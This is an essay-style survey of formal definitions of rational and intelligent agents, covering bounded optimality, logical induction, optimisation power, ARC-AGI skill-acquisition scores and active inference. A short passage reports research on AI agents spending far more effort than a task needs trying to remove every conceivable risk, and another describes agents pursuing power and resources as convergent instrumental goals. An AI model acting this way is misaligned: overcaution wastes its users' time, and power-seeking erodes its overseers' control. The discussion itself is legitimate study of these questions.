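A simulated mail sorter shows the same effect on a larger scale. The sorter reads the postcode on each letter and has to choose a bin before the next letter arrives, or reject the letter. Russell and Subramanian gave it 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and assumed slower networks read more accurately. They compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network. Both worked best at about 6 letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware.

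A short network gives the sorter an answer to use if the next letter comes early, so the advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. The 7% figure depends on the assumed relation between time and accuracy, so it illustrates what a better program can gain and is not an estimate for real post offices.

The sorter starts afresh with every letter, but most agents can store the result of a computation and reuse it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that AIXI leaves out these savings because it evaluates policies without counting its own computation. The paper measures how much help an agent still needs by the length of the shortest extra input that would let it reach a required performance from its current state within a given amount of work. By this measure, an agent that has already built a useful table needs less help than one that has to work everything out again, so building the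 table may be worthwhile even if it delays the present decision.

### One program for every deadline

A program can fail to be strictly bounded optimal just because another program does the same work with one fewer instruction. Computer scientists avoid this problem by ignoring constant factors when they compare algorithms, and Russell and Subramanian do something similar.

A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is a single number $k$ such that, on a machine $k$ times faster, it does at least as well in the worst case as every other program does on the original machine. This has to hold for all environments above some level of complexity. The fastest algorithms for ordinary problems such as sorting are a special case.

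With this definition, one universal program can handle every deadline. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. None of the three rules above finishes within 1 second. The quick rule is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and the slow rule is best for 8, so the universal program runs the quick rule twice and then the slow one.

On a machine four times faster, it has the quick rule's answer after 0.5 seconds and the slow rule's after 2.75. On the original machine, running the quick rule and then the medium one gives answers after 2 and 7 seconds. The universal program is never behind, and with the uncertain deadline it is worth about 0.55 instead of 0.25. (A program designed for the faster machine could do better still. The slow rule alone would be worth 0.58.)

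The factor of four comes from the doubling. For a 5-second deadline, the universal program has to finish its 8-second attempt, and all its attempts through that one take at most $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15$ seconds, which is less than $4 \times 5$. In general, the attempt it has to finish is less than twice as long as the real deadline, and the earlier attempts together take less time than that one. If delay makes an answer less valuable but there is no deadline, someone also has to specify how good an answer must be before the program stops.

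The definition places no limit on $k$, so a program that needs a machine a million times faster also qualifies. Russell and Subramanian would be satisfied with an asymptotically optimal program "unless $k$ were enormous". The definition is reasonable for comparing designs, but an agent with a deadline has to use the machine it has.

### What the judge still has to supply

Like perfect rationality, bounded optimality needs a prior and a utility function, and the designer supplies both. The distribution of deadlines is part of the prior, and changing it alone changed which program in the table was best. The dogmatic prior causes the same trouble as before. If the designer is nearly certain that the robot will go to hell when it stops twitching, the bounded-optimal program is "always twitch", which even the smallest machine can run.

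The standard also depends on the machine. If the machine in the example were twice as fast, the slow rule would be worth 0.455 and the medium rule 0.375. The medium rule would no longer be optimal, even though it would do better than on the slower machine. A thermostat may well run the best program that fits on its chip, while a supercomputer runs one slightly worse than the best it could. The thermostat is then bounded-optimal and the supercomputer isn't, but few people would call the thermostat more intelligent. We could compare the two by expected utility instead, but that score would depend on the prior, as universal intelligence does.

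It is hard to say which parts of a person are the machine and which are the program. A habit learned in childhood could belong to either. If we count everything about someone's brain as part of the machine, that machine can run only one program, and the person is optimal whatever they do.

The best program may also be harder to find than the best action. Russell and Subramanian had an efficient method for their sequences of rules, because they could prove that the rules should run in order of quality. There is no such method for programs in general. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes bounded optimality as moving the decision problem from the agent to its designer. The designer also has limited time, and must decide how long to search for a better program.

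The definition is still coherent, because we can judge a program by how close it comes to the best one even if nobody knows how to find it. But Russell and Subramanian wanted a standard that real systems can meet, and this one can be met only in the weak sense that the best program exists somewhere among $2^{2^{26}}$ others.

The remaining objection concerns the cost of thinking. Many models include this cost in what the agent maximises. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes agents that trade expected utility against the effort of deliberating or of departing from a default policy. In a common version, the agent takes action $a$ with probability

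$$p(a) \propto p_0(a)\, e^{\beta u(a)},$$

where $p_0$ is its default and $\beta$ is larger when thinking is cheaper. Suppose a driver expects 13 minutes by the bridge and 20 by the road, and would by default choose each half the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the driver takes the bridge 67% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the figure is 99.9%.

*Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) treats the textbook perfect maximiser as the limit of such an agent when $\beta$ is infinite, and an agent that acts purely from habit as the limit when $\beta$ is 0. This elegantly puts both on one scale, but it also gives an observer another way to call any behaviour rational. If we set the default to whatever the agent does and $\beta$ to 0, even the twitching robot counts as a rational agent that is too limited to deliberate. As with invented goals, the remedy is to establish the agent's computational limits from evidence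 other than the behaviour we want to judge.

### Do people think for the right length of time?

Psychologists have turned bounded optimality into a method for studying the mind. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) treats human thought as the optimal use of limited computational resources. Lieder (2020) explains that the researcher specifies the purpose of a mental process and the resources available for it, then derives the mechanism that would make the best use of those resources. Some apparent errors may turn out to be sensible shortcuts. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) adds that AI alignment researchers have taken up the approach because the people AI systems are meant to serve have limited cognitive abilities.

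Icard's *Resource Rationality* uses the theory both as a standard for assessing decisions and as a source of hypotheses about how the mind works. These roles can conflict. A researcher who adjusts the assumed costs until people's behaviour counts as optimal may describe the behaviour well, but has not shown that it is rational.

Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) avoid this by measuring the costs separately. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, they analysed about 12.5 million games. For each position, they used a chess engine to compare the move that looks best at a glance with the move that looks best after a deep search. The benefit of thinking is the difference in the probability of winning between the two moves, which is 0 if the obvious move is also the best one.

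Players thought longer when thinking was worth more. As the benefit of thinking rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move rose by about 0.67 seconds in games where each player had 60 seconds, and by about 6.7 seconds in games where each had 600. Stronger players adjusted their time more closely to the benefit, though the difference was modest.

Players can't know how much thinking will help before they have done it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the benefit a player could expect, given how uncertain the position was. This expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players took longer when it seemed that a deep search might change their move, even in positions where it would not have.

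Russek and colleagues used the results of the games to estimate how much a second on the clock was worth, by calculating how much less often players won from equally good positions when they had less time left. From this they worked out the longest time worth spending for a given benefit. This limit rises more and more slowly as the benefit grows, and so did the players' thinking times.

The model matches the shape of the curves but not the number of seconds, because it needs an adjustable factor to convert the engine's search times into human ones. People also departed from the optimal policy, which is to speed up steadily as the clock runs down. They were slowest at intermediate times. Even with the same position and time left, their speed depended on how much time the game had started with, which should make no difference. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a separate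 habit for each type of game. The study is good evidence that people respond sensibly to the benefits and drawbacks of thinking, but weaker evidence that they do so optimally.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues doubt that optimising under constraints can explain how limited minds cope, because optimisation "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added". Lieder and Griffiths reply that people rarely have to solve this optimisation problem themselves, because evolution has already found good mechanisms for most of their decisions.

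In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue that this only moves the hard problem to evolution. Evolution, as they describe it, has to find a way of choosing actions that achieves at least a certain average quality while using less than a set amount of resources. They prove that this is NP-hard by showing that a fast solution would also give a fast solution to a problem already known to be NP-hard. On the usual assumptions about computation, random search doesn't avoid the difficulty. A perfect maximiser would be easy to evolve, because a program that tries every action and picks the best is short, but it would take too long to run.

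The result holds even if the mind only has to be good enough, and even if the threshold for that is low. But like other hardness results, it concerns the worst case. It rules out a process that reliably finds a good mind for every possible set of situations, whereas evolution only had to find one for the situations our ancestors met. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly" in this respect. Their proof still shows that an appeal to evolution is incomplete until someone explains what makes the world friendly.

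*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) divides the effort an agent uses on a task by the minimum that would have been enough, so a score of 5 means the agent used five times the necessary effort. The paper regards an agent that tries to remove every conceivable risk from a trivial task as irrational, not cautious. This may be too harsh on some agents, because the minimum comes from an oracle that already knows what the task needs. An agent that doesn't know this may be right to check. Russek and colleagues' distinction between the actual and expected benefit of thinking would help here too.

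### Uncertainty about unfinished computations

An agent that stops thinking early has to act on unfinished calculations. Suppose someone offers it a bet that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The agent could settle this by arithmetic alone, without observing the world, but it may not have time.

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because every statement implies every mathematical truth. An agent certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is a 7. An agent with perfectly consistent probabilities already knows the result of every calculation and never has any reason to think, so ordinary probability theory is useless for deciding how much thinking is worthwhile.

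*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) replaces perfect consistency with a weaker requirement, based on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays \$1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The agent's probability for the statement is the price at which anyone can buy or sell the share, so a probability of 50% means a price of 50 cents. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a fast program can make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited amount.

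Suppose the price of "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" stayed near 30 cents for ever larger $n$. A trader could sell one share for each digit and pay out \$1 on about a tenth of them, earning an average of 20 cents a share for ever. This strategy is simple, so a logical inductor's prices have to move towards 10 cents, provided no fast program can predict the digits. Or suppose two statements can't both be true, but a share of each costs 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each receives \$1.20 and pays out at most \$1. When such mistakes form a pattern that a fast program can detect, a logical inductor learns to avoid them, often long before the inductor could prove either statement.

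The idea is a version of the Dutch book argument in which a logical inductor only has to be safe from bets that someone could find in a reasonable time.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets their requirement, so logical inductors are computable, but they call the algorithm impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, may take a very long time to behave well, and doesn't choose which questions to work on. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation the reasoner needs for a given task. We therefore can't use the theory to say how well an agent with ten minutes to think ought to do.

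### Learning which advice to trust

Oesterheld and colleagues apply a similar idea to actions. They imagine an agent that can have either 0.6 for certain or the value of the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit and taking it if it is 1. Calculating it is almost certainly impossible, so the sensible choice is 0.6. They ask what an agent should learn from a long series of decisions. They don't try to say what it should do the first time it faces such a choice, or how it could best use ten hours on a particular computer, because they think no general theory could do that.

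Their agent considers a set of hypotheses, for example all programs that run within a certain time. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses an option and gives its own estimate of the reward. It is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
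- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent has tested the hypothesis, and the total by which the rewards fell short of its promises grows without limit.

One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the action, and keeps the reward. Suppose one hypothesis always bets on a digit of π and promises 0.9. It earns 0.5 on average, so it loses about 0.4 each time it wins the auction and soon runs out of money. A hypothesis that takes the certain 0.6 and promises 0.6 breaks even, so it can keep bidding. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to an unlimited amount, so a hypothesis that has run out of money can always bid again, though less and less often.

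The agent can also handle choices that standard theory makes contradictory. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, while option B gives 1 if the agent's program would choose A and 0 if it would choose B. An agent that knew the value of every option would know its own choice. If that choice were A, B would be worth 1 and the agent should choose B. If it were B, B would be worth 0 and the agent should choose A. The inductive agent doesn't need to work out what B would have given. It finds that choosing B always gives 0 and that a hypothesis predicting 0.5 for A is always right, so it learns to choose A almost every time. By similar reasoning, it learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem.

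This agent has a milder version of AIXItl's problem, which was that it ran far slower than the programs it was choosing between. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent must be slower than the hypotheses it considers, but the extra factor in its running time can grow as slowly as we like.

Two agents that meet these conditions may learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they may instead settle close to any other pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself. The agent also considers only the reward from its present decision. It has to keep testing hypotheses that predict a higher reward than it expects, and the two conditions allow it to test one whose recommended action will ruin all its later choices.

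The agent's set of hypotheses partly serves as a prior, since the agent learns nothing from advice it never considers. But the order in which it tries them doesn't affect the guarantee, which concerns only the long run. An agent that chose at random for a million years and then started holding auctions would meet both conditions. Bounded optimality, by contrast, applies from the start, even to the first ten seconds, but a designer can hope to find the program it requires only for a very simple agent.

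## Do rival definitions of intelligence avoid priors and utilities?

Some definitions of intelligence don't refer to the best action, and instead measure how unlikely an agent's results are, how fast it learns, how much power it gains, or how well its habits suit its surroundings. But anyone who applies them still has to decide what counts as success and how much each test case matters. The optimal-action definition uses a utility function for the first decision and a prior for the second.

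### Counting bits of optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to develop functional decision theory, measures how small a target an agent hits. The method in *Measuring Optimization Power* is to rank all possible outcomes and find the proportion that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. If $P_0$ gives the probability of each outcome when no agent is trying to influence it, the *optimisation power* behind an outcome $x$ is

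$$-\log_2 P_0(\text{something at least as good as } x)$$

bits. An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least as good.

The formula needs only a ranking of outcomes, but an observer who chooses the ranking afterwards can still give any agent a high score. If a robot has three possible actions and twitches ten times in a row, ranking that sequence above the other 59,048 gives the robot almost 16 bits. Yudkowsky raises the same worry about 30 coin tosses, which would score 30 bits if we supposed that a mind wanted exactly that string. His answer, which resembles Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness, is that we should credit a system with a goal only if stating the goal and the system's power shortens our description of what happens. Stating a random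 string of 30 tosses as the goal takes about 30 bits, so it doesn't shorten the description.

The baseline $P_0$ matters just as much. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* interprets it as our beliefs about what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. A commenter there points out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. If half of all wanderers would come across a taco in Berkeley, but only one in a million would in the desert, getting one scores 1 bit in Berkeley and about 20 bits in the desert. The commenter thinks that finding the right baseline is essentially the entire problem. The score also ignores effort, so pressing a button that brings about the best possible world scores enormously more than pressing the button beside it and getting a taco.

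A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. One remedy in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is to count utility upwards from the worst outcome and measure the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 9 and 10. The best one accounts for 10/19 of the total, which gives 0.93 bits. Adding a catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening raises the best outcome's score to 1.58 bits, even though the outcomes that can happen are the same as before.

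### Dividing by resources

A rich person can achieve unlikely things by paying for them. To separate intelligence from wealth, Yudkowsky proposes dividing optimisation power by the resources used. He also requires the agent to succeed in many domains. Deep Blue is superb at chess but can't do anything else. Evolution works in every domain that affects survival, but it is very inefficient because it has to test each design on real organisms.

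The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, and that we should study how output changes as each input changes. Random search illustrates the problem. With very many possible outcomes, the best of 1,024 random tries scores about 11 bits on average, and the best of a million scores about 21. The larger search finds a much better outcome, but its score per try is about 500 times lower. A single random guess has the highest ratio of all, averaging 1.4 bits.

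Resources are also hard to define. A diamond is worth a lot in a city and very little to someone dying of thirst in a desert. Another commenter pointed out that the definition becomes circular if a resource is anything an intelligent agent could use.

A definition that requires success in many domains still depends on a prior. Yudkowsky accepts that, given the no-free-lunch theorems, no agent can do well in all possible universes. He describes the human domain as something like fairly simple processes in orderly universes, and adds that he could describe it more exactly if he could write out a person's prior.

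### Learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that we should measure how efficiently a system acquires skills instead of how skilled it already is. Michael Timothy Bennett gives a reason for this in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022). An agent could memorise a successful series of actions for every environment on a long list. It would then achieve its goals in a wide range of environments, but it would fail in any environment that wasn't on the list.

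In simplified form, Chollet's score is the average, over a chosen set of tasks, of

$$\omega_T\,\frac{G_T}{P_T + E_T}.$$

Here $G_T$ is the generalisation difficulty of task $T$, or how far the task goes beyond what the system has prepared for. $P_T$ is the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and $E_T$ is the relevant information it gains from experience while learning. The weight $\omega_T$ is the value the judge places on reaching a required level of skill. Suppose two systems reach that level on a task with $G_T = 0.6$ and $\omega_T = 1$, and both start with $P_T = 0.1$. If one needs $E_T = 0.2$ and the other needs $E_T = 1.1$, they score 2 and 0.5.

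Chollet calls $P_T$ the system's "priors", which include built-in knowledge of any kind as well as probabilities. A system with more built-in knowledge scores lower for the same result. Chollet openly chooses the tasks and their weights, which reflect the judge's own prior over environments, and the level of skill that counts as success.

His ARC-AGI tests apply the idea through puzzles that require only very basic knowledge, such as the concept of an object, counting and simple geometry. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this knowledge "Core Knowledge priors" and explains that the public training tasks introduce all of it. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, it plays unfamiliar games without being told the rules or the goal.

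AI systems have improved quickly on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder. Scores have risen greatly since then, but they vary with the setup.

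| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, provider's setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard setup, 81.2%. In that setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the provider's setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model. A judge therefore has to decide whether this memory is part of the agent.

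ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 tests, compares GPT-6 Astra with members of the public in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On 96% of levels, the model, running in the provider's setup, needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. The foundation had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. GPT-6 Astra evidently needs less experience of a new game than most people do. But Chollet's definition also counts what a system knows at the start, and action counts don't measure how much of a model's training, or a person's childhood, helps with these games.

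The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4, whose tasks will require new ideas. If the designers choose new tasks whenever AI systems master the old ones, they change the weights $\omega_T$.

Chollet measures knowledge and experience by description length, so his score depends on a reference machine. Bennett agrees that intelligence is the ability to generalise, but rejects simplicity as a guide because of this dependence. Among rules that fit the same examples, he chooses the *weakest*, the one that applies to the most tasks, instead of the shortest. Someone who has watched a few games of chess could memorise them or learn the rules, and the rules are weaker because they apply to every game. Bennett proves that choosing the weakest rules maximises intelligence in his framework, and in his experiments weakness outperformed description length. His approach avoids the reference machine, but it requires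 a finite vocabulary for describing tasks, and simply counting tasks gives each one the same weight. A vocabulary that divided one task into a thousand variants would therefore favour rules that handle those variants.

### Goals that help with almost anything

If a judge rewards only staples, a brilliant paperclip maker can score no better than a robot that just twitches. To avoid calling the paperclip maker stupid, the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposes that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve *convergent instrumental goals*, which are goals that help with almost any other goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes resources, information and improved thinking as clear ways for an agent to gain the power to achieve its goals. A paperclip maker and a staple maker both need energy, so we can compare how well they obtain it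 without deciding which product is better.

To say that something helps with "almost any" goal, we need a way of counting goals. Suppose going left leads to one outcome, while going right lets the agent choose between two others. If every ranking of the three outcomes is equally likely, the best one is on the right two times out of three, so going right is better for most goals. Now suppose an agent that goes left also chooses one of ten colours for a wall, and we count each colour as a different outcome. Ten of the twelve outcomes are now on the left, so going left is better for most goals. To choose between these counts, we have to decide how likely an agent is to care about the wall's colour. Taylor's definition therefore replaces a single utility function with a prior over utility functions.

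Taylor calls the definition rough and describes goals that would distort the score. An agent that wants to die as soon as possible has little use for resources, however cleverly it pursues death, and a very impatient agent would also neglect them. Other goals might raise the score by luck. Taylor imagines agents that believe in Newtonian physics but want to arrange matter in ways that, unknown to them, produce working quantum computers. They would acquire a powerful technology that most believers in Newtonian physics would miss. She also worries that the definition may depend on von Neumann and Morgenstern's idea of an agent.

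The score also depends on when we measure the resources. A stamp collector that gathers energy for a century and then turns all of it into stamps loses its high score just as it succeeds. It could keep the score by hoarding energy forever, but then it would never get any stamps.

One commenter on Taylor's proposal objected that instrumental goals matter only to agents that act more than once. Answering a single mathematics question may take intelligence, but the agent has no later step to prepare for. The commenter would accept achieving instrumental goals as a measure of intelligence but not as its definition. Taylor replied that she is more interested in agents that act over many steps, which inventing a new technology would require. That focus is sensible, but it leaves out part of what people mean by intelligence.

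Another commenter pointed out that two equally capable agents may control different parts of the world, and that their abilities overlap more only as both become very capable. For weaker agents, the score would then depend on which resources the judge counted. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, tries to reduce the usual instrumental goals to curiosity and "empowerment", which means having many options with predictable results, but admits there is no precise list of instrumental goals to check this against.

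### Good enough results and suitable rules

Herbert Simon thought that people often *satisfice*, which means they look through their options until they find one that is good enough. Suppose a tenant scores flats from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and each viewing deducts 2 points from the final result. If the tenant takes the first flat that scores at least 80, the average score is 90 after an average of 5 viewings, or 80 after deductions. Waiting for one that scores at least 95 gives an average of 97.5 after an average of 20 viewings, or 57.5 after deductions. Accepting anything above 50 gives an average of 71 after deductions.

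No other threshold does better than 80, so this satisficer also maximises expected utility. But 80 is the best threshold only for this distribution of flats. In a town where no flat scores above 50, the same tenant would search forever. Simon expected people to lower their standards when good options are hard to find, but how quickly a tenant should do so depends on how good the remaining flats are likely to be.

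Gigerenzer's *ecological rationality* judges a rule by how well it suits the environment in which people use it. By this standard, a simple rule can beat an optimising model. Suppose a chain of bakeries wants to estimate the average daily demand at each shop and scores each estimate by its squared error. The average across all shops is 100 loaves, with a standard deviation of 5 between shops. Sales at any one shop vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 20.

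After four days, the optimising model uses the average of each shop's sales so far, the estimate that best fits that shop's record. Its mean squared error is $20^2/4 = 100$. The rule "assume 100 everywhere" ignores the record and has a mean squared error of only $5^2 = 25$. The model needs 16 days of sales to reduce its error to 25.

The simple rule wins because the shops are so similar. If the standard deviation between shops were 20, the rule's error would be 400 and the model would win easily. Choosing the environment therefore does much of the work of a prior, and we can give the same information to the model. If it expects each shop's average to be near 100, with a standard deviation of 5, it moves its estimate only a fifth of the way from 100 towards the observed average. Its mean squared error is then

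$$0.8^2 \times 25 + 0.2^2 \times 100 = 20,$$

which beats both of the others.

A simple rule cannot do better on average than a policy that maximises expected utility for the true distribution of environments, unless we account for limits on computation, as bounded optimality does. But people rarely know that distribution, so Gigerenzer's approach is valuable in practice. A rule that has worked in one place for years may reflect the distribution there better than any prior they could write down. It would still be risky to call the rule's user intelligent in general, since the same rule may fail elsewhere.

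### Goals as predictions

*Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, expresses goals in the same form as beliefs. As Levine explains, the agent has a goal distribution $g$, which gives high probability to the observations it wants, and it acts to make its observations unsurprising under $g$. For example, if someone's goal distribution gives high probability to a body temperature near 37°C, getting cold is surprising under $g$, and dressing warmly makes it less likely.

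For the driver who wants a short trip, let $g$ halve with every extra 10 minutes. Trips of 10, 20 and 40 minutes then have probabilities of 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. The surprise of an observation $x$ is $-\log_2 g(x)$ bits. If the bridge is open with probability 0.9, taking it has an expected surprise of

$$0.9\log_2\tfrac{13}{8} + 0.1\log_2 13 \approx 1.00,$$

while the road has 1.70. The driver takes the bridge, as before, because minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility with $u = \log_2 g$. Levine notes that we can write any bounded utility function on observations this way. An onlooker can therefore invent a goal distribution as easily as a utility function. And since $g$ covers only observations, an agent that wants to see its stamps every morning would be just as satisfied with a convincing film of them.

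The driver still needs both a belief (the 90%) and a goal ($g$), even though the two now have the same form. Critics of the theory argued that an agent with no separate goal distribution, which only tried to avoid observations that were surprising given its own predictions, would look for a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual reply is that $g$ makes a dark room surprising to an agent that wants something else, and that the agent also values information. This answers the objection, but only by keeping a utility function and calling it a goal distribution.

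Valuing information for its own sake can change which action an agent chooses. An active-inference agent subtracts from the expected surprise the number of bits it expects to learn about the hidden state of the world. Suppose the bridge is open with probability 0.6, so it takes 22 minutes on average and the road takes 20. The expected surprises are 1.90 and 1.70 bits, which favours the road. But driving to the bridge reveals whether it is open, which provides 0.97 bits of information. If taking the road reveals nothing about the bridge, an active-inference agent chooses the bridge, even if it is leaving town for good and will never use the information. Levine describes this direct interest in information as a substitute for planning that takes less computation, since the agent doesn't have to work out which facts will be useful later.

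How much an agent will sacrifice for information depends on the scale of $g$. If $g$ halved with every extra minute instead of every ten, the bridge's disadvantage would grow from 0.2 bits to 2, and the driver would take the road. In active inference, multiplying every utility by ten can change the best action, which it never does for an agent that maximises expected utility. Someone therefore has to choose the scale as well as the goal and the beliefs.
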